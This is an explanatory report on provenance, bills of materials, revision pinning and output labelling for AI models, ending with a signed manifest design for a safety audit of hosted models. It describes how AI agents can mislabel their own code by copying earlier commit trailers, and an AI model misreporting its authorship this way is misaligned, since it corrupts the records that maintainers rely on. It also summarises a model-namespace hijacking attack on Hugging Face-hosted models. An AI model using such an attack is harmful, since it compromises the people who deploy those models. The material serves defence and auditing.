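Software developers keep signed records of how they built each file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for these records and for grading how far to trust them. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists the contents of an SLSA provenance record: the finished file, the system that built it, the build instructions and parameters, and the dependencies. A related framework, in-toto, provides a format for signed claims about each step. According to SLSA's *What's new*, the current version is 1.2, which adds requirements for source code.

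For a model, the equivalent of the build is training. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an in-toto record with these contents:

- the datasets, their versions or hashes, and how the developer sampled from them
- the training scripts and configuration
- the software environment
- the main training settings, including random seeds
- the type of chip and its software
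- the start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the hashes of the resulting weights

The developer signs the record through Sigstore and ties it to the hash of the weights, so nobody can attach it to a different model. If the developer started from an existing model, the record can list that model's hash as another input. A user can then trace a fine-tuned model back to its parent if each developer along the way kept a record.

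Models differ from software mainly in that outsiders usually can't repeat the build. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that a reproducible build always produces a bit-for-bit identical file from the same source, so a sceptic can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Training contains too much random variation for this. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can reconstruct a training record afterwards either, which makes the original record "the only authoritative account" of where the weights came from. A verifier can therefore confirm who signed a claim about the training data, but usually not whether the claim is true.

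Proprietary developers also have reasons to keep the record secret. One possible compromise is a verification summary, for which SLSA has a suggested format. An outside checker could read the confidential record and publish only a signed statement of what it had confirmed, though the public would still have to trust the checker.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek's V4 models, describes a pipeline that writes a manifest at each of five stages: two rounds of training, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment, and benchmark evaluation. One copy of each manifest goes into a central registry and another stays with the files it describes. Someone who receives only the benchmark results can therefore trace them back to a deployment and a set of weights. This is close to what an audit of a hosted model needs, but it depends on one project having access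 to all five stages.

### Listing the components

A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components. When somebody finds a flaw in a popular library, companies can search their lists to see which products use that library. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. SPDX 3.0 has fields for a model's type, training information, settings, limitations and performance. A CycloneDX file can include a model card, a structured description of the model, including its architecture, datasets and test results.

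Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX 1.6 to record facts that a company should check before it deploys a model: the model's name, version and hash, whether it comes with custom code, the results of malware scans, and the permissions it needs. They also record whether the file format is safe to load, because some older formats can run hidden code when a program opens the file.

Someone still has to fill in a model's bill of materials correctly. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif criticizes SPDX and CycloneDX for describing a model's history without cryptographic verification. Tan and colleagues propose bundling the bill of materials with Sigstore signatures, which would show who wrote it and that nobody had altered it since. But the signatures would still be valid if the writer had left out a component.

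*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes kBs-aibom, a tool that produces CycloneDX bills of materials for running systems, including inference services and evaluation software. It marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved, and points to the evidence. This suits hosted models well, because an entry such as "Claude Fable 5, declared by the gateway" gives the source of the model name as well as the name itself.

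Even an accurate bill of materials can't show which model answered a particular request. For the 1,000-prompt audit, it would list the target, the auditor, the judge and the gateway. If the gateway sent 30 of the judge's transcripts to another host, the list would not change.

### Pinning a revision instead of a name

In 2016, somebody removed a package called left-pad from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and thousands of projects could no longer build. Ristea and Mavroudis use this case to show how fragile a package name is. Programmers now commonly use a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency, often with its hash. A later installation either gets the same files or fails.

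Many people who download models still rely on names. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, a name consists of an author and a model, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. A program that requests a model by this name alone gets the latest version. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker could take over such a name.

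The simplest attack starts when an author deletes their Hugging Face account. An attacker can then register the freed username and upload a malicious model at the old address. Downloads fail between the deletion and the takeover, so users have some chance of noticing.

If an author transfers a model to a new owner, for example after a company takeover, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs continue to work. If the old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect. Programs that use the old name then download the attacker's model without any interruption to warn their users.

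Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both still offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. On each platform, the researchers took over one abandoned name and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own server. When the platform deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it. They then removed the malicious code.

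The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google has since scanned for abandoned models every day and blocked them from being deployed. When the study appeared that September, the researchers said the underlying risk still existed.

Developers can protect themselves by setting `revision` to a commit hash, which identifies one saved version of the repository. An attacker who takes over the name can't supply different files under the same hash, so the download should fail. A branch or tag name doesn't give this protection, because whoever controls the repository can point it to a different version. Pinning also doesn't help if the original model is no longer available, so Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a scanned copy in trusted storage for important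 systems. They also recommend searching code for model names in unexpected places, such as default settings and comments.

A snapshot name is the closest equivalent to a pinned revision for a hosted model, but it works only if the provider keeps serving the same model under that name. A pipeline can also restrict a gateway to one host and turn off fallback to other hosts. If the provider redirects a retired name, as DeepSeek did with `deepseek-v4-flash`, requests still succeed, much as they do after a transfer on Hugging Face. A lockfile is designed to cause an error in this situation, but here the pipeline has to check the served model's name and raise the error itself.

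### Labelling stored outputs

Developers also label what a model produces, particularly code, which people may use for years after the API logs are gone. One method is to add a trailer, a line at the end of a Git commit message. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* originally told contributors to add an `Assisted-by` trailer with the name of the AI tool and the model version, such as `Claude:claude-3-opus`.

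In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing these details with `Assisted-by: LLM`. He argued that naming models gave their developers free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that the original rule was meant to help maintainers find affected code if a court ruled against a particular model on copyright grounds, or if a model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. He couldn't guess whether the rule would ever prove useful for either purpose.

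Corbet also counted 706 changes with the trailer in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He thought people were widely ignoring the rule. He later said that at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before accepting changes. By August, the Linux kernel documentation for upcoming changes had adopted the shorter form.

The labels people did add were inconsistent. *[RFC PATCH] checkpatch*, a March 2026 discussion, lists some examples. One trailer read `unnamed:deepseek-v3.2`, which named a model but no tool, and another read only `gkh_clanker_2000`. A search for one model's code would have missed anything with a label like the second, along with all unlabelled AI code. Brauner was therefore probably right that the labels were of little use as they stood. But without the model's name, nobody can run the searches Corbet described, even for careful contributors.

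AI agents often write these labels themselves, which is another source of error. Claude adds the trailer and fills in its own model's identifier under QEMU's *CLAUDE.md*, an instruction file for agents working on the open-source machine emulator. If a fallback moves the work from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and the system prompt still names Fable, Opus will probably label its code as Fable's.

Agents can also copy labels from earlier work. A bug report on the Cursor code editor's user forum describes an agent that imitated trailers in a project's history and credited the wrong person. Cursor's software was supposed to add the correct name but skipped this step because a trailer was already there. The error concerned a human co-author, but a model's name could be wrong for the same reason. It is safer for the tool to write the label from the API response and overwrite anything the agent wrote.

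Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a more detailed format. Each record links a range of lines in a file to the conversation that produced them and marks the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Ranges from the same conversation can have different contributors, so the format can represent a handoff from Fable to Opus.

However, the model identifier is optional in Agent Trace, so a valid record can mark lines 1 to 50 as AI-written without naming a model. The format also has only one field for the identifier, so a tool could enter either the requested or the served model, and a reader couldn't tell which. The specification includes no way to verify the name. Its example of a content hash uses MurmurHash, which is good for finding code that has moved but offers no protection against tampering.

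Agent Trace is still at version 0.1.0, and its status in November 2026 was "RFC" (request for comments). Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, rated it "Assess" in April and reported early interest from teams that wanted to trace AI changes (*Agent Trace*, 2026).

### Where hosted models differ

Hosted models with identical weights can behave differently, whereas identical copies of an ordinary program usually behave the same under the same settings. An accurate hash of the weights would be the same for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but Fable's classifiers could lead to very different results in an audit of dangerous prompts.

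A provider could publish separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers and the routing rules. Outsiders could then see which part had changed, even if the contents were secret. But they would still have to trust the provider that the hashes matched the system producing the answers, unless something like hardware attestation linked the two.

Public vulnerability records, known as CVEs, list the affected versions of a program, so users can check whether they need to update. But a researcher who finds a flaw in a hosted model can often give only the model's name and the date, so a customer who reads the warning a month later can't tell whether the flaw is still there.

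Software developers save work by reusing a test result until one of the program's dependencies changes. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that this is safe only if the list of dependencies is complete, and cites research that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. Those developers could inspect their dependencies, but a customer of a hosted model can't see its classifiers or serving software, so an unchanged list of the customer's known dependencies is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

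| Practice | Version or status | What it establishes for downloaded weights | Limit for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signing | OpenSSF format; library version 1.1.1 by December 2025 | Who signed the files, and that nobody has changed them | The customer has no files to check |
| Build provenance | SLSA 1.2 | Which data, code and parent model the developer says it used | The customer can't link the record to an answer |
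| Bill of materials | AI fields in SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 | What the publisher says the system contains | The list doesn't cover individual requests |
| Revision pinning | Available on Hugging Face, but many projects use only names | The same files as before, or an error | A snapshot name relies on the provider's promise |
| Output labels | Agent Trace 0.1.0; kernel trailers now omit the model | Which model the tool or author says wrote the output | The label usually repeats the provider's statement |

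### A manifest for the 1,000-prompt audit

A customer can't hash a hosted model, but can keep a signed record of every request and response. Suppose the example audit uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, Claude Fable 5 as the target and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, all through one gateway. A run manifest would have 3,000 entries, one for each request. The fourth prompt asks for help breaking into a computer network, and this is the entry for the target's answer:

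| Field | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Row and role | Row 4, target | Verified |
| Requested model | `claude-fable-5` | Verified |
| Address called | The gateway's web address | Verified |
| Provider behind the gateway | Anthropic | Reported by the gateway |
| Settings | Limit of 2,000 tokens; defaults for the rest | Verified as sent, but not as applied |
| Hash of the request | SHA-256 of the system prompt and all messages | Verified |
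| Hash of the response | SHA-256 of the text and metadata received | Verified |
| Request IDs | One from the pipeline, one from the provider | The pipeline's is verified; the provider's is reported |
| Time | Sent 14:02:07 UTC, completed 14:02:19 UTC | Verified by the pipeline's clock |
| Fallback policy | No fallback for any role | Verified as the team's rule, but not as the gateway's behaviour |
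| Served model | `claude-opus-4-8` | Reported |
| Attempts | Fable 5 declined (`cyber`); Opus 4.8 answered | Reported |
| Reference test | Target passed before the run, with 250 requests | Statistical evidence |
| Decision | Quarantine | Verified |

"Verified" here means the pipeline chose, measured or computed the value itself. "Reported" means it copied the value from another company's response. Readers of the published audit have to trust the researchers even for the verified fields, although they could check the hashes against the archived requests and responses.

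The web address a request was sent to is easy to leave out of a record, but it can matter more than the model's name. Zhang and colleagues found their shadow APIs by looking for code that had replaced the official provider's address while keeping the official model name. A record with only the model name would have looked normal. Eleven of the 17 services ran on open-source gateway software that can reroute and retry requests automatically. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose where their requests went and, where feasible, verify it.

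Hashes let the researchers publish the manifest without publishing 400 dangerous prompts. An auditor with access to the private archive can later confirm that each prompt matches its hash in the manifest. But someone who guesses a short prompt can check the guess by hashing it. Adding a long random string to each prompt before hashing prevents this, as long as the string stays in the private archive.

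The hashes can also connect the three roles. The judge's entry should include the hash of the target response that the judge scored. If a retry rule produced two answers to the same prompt, the manifest would then show which one the judge scored.

After the run, the researchers can sign the manifest and store a copy next to the results, as the *SLAI T-Rex* pipeline does. The signature helps show that nobody changed the record afterwards. It doesn't verify the reported fields, so `claude-opus-4-8` would still be whatever name the gateway sent.

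### What to do about a mismatch

The entry for row 4 conflicts with the team's no-fallback rule. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks model files before deployment and allows, quarantines or blocks them. An audit can handle individual answers in a similar way, by labelling the answer and continuing, quarantining the row, or stopping the run. The team should choose the rules before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to keep the mismatches that suit its conclusion.

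Missing information should count as a mismatch. Otherwise a gateway that switches models would pass the check if it deleted the `model` field but fail if it reported the switch. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* applies the same principle to software releases, using a "fail-closed" gate that withholds approval when it lacks valid evidence.

In row 4, the pipeline saves the answer, keeps it out of the results, and continues. It doesn't resend the prompt automatically, because a second answer might hide that the first came from another model. The team has also set a limit of five mismatches in the first 50 rows. In the earlier example, Fable's classifier diverted 280 of the 1,000 prompts. If the prompts are in random order, the sixth mismatch will occur around row 21 on average, and the run will stop after about 63 of its 3,000 requests.

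The team then looks for the cause. All six prompts were dangerous, and every response lists a declined attempt by Fable 5. The likeliest explanation is that the gateway had turned on Anthropic's fallback option for all its customers. What the team should do next depends on the claim it wants to make:

- If the claim is about a product that includes the fallback, the team can change the rule, restart the run and continue with a label. It would report the 7.4% compliance rate as "Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8".
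- If the claim is about Fable's weights, the team should stay stopped and look for access without the classifier. Quarantining the affected rows would leave only the 120 dangerous prompts that the classifier let through.

Quarantine works better when the switch is unrelated to the prompt's content. After a ten-minute outage, for example, the team can rerun the affected rows and replace the quarantined answers. How much it has to repeat depends on which model was switched. If it was the judge, the transcript is still good and only needs a new score. If it was the target, the row needs a new answer and a new score. If it was the auditor, which writes the prompt, the team has to repeat the whole row.

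A failed reference test is harder to handle because it doesn't identify the affected rows. Suppose every response is labeled with the right judge's name, but a test at the end of the run suggests that another model has been answering. If the last successful test was before the run, all 1,000 scores are in doubt. Testing all three roles at the start and after every 250 rows would reduce the number in doubt to 250.

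The 15 tests in that schedule, at 250 requests each, would take 3,750 requests, more than the audit itself. But the questions are so short that the tests could cost under a dollar in total at the prices Miao and colleagues report. False alarms are a bigger drawback. If each test wrongly fails a genuine model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 independent tests is about 54%. The team should therefore repeat a failed test with a fresh sample before it quarantines 250 rows.

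The reference test uses harmless questions, so it would not detect the classifier's 280 fallbacks. Checking the served model's name would detect those fallbacks but not a substitution by a dishonest gateway. A team that skips either check should state in the manifest which kind of switch it could have missed.
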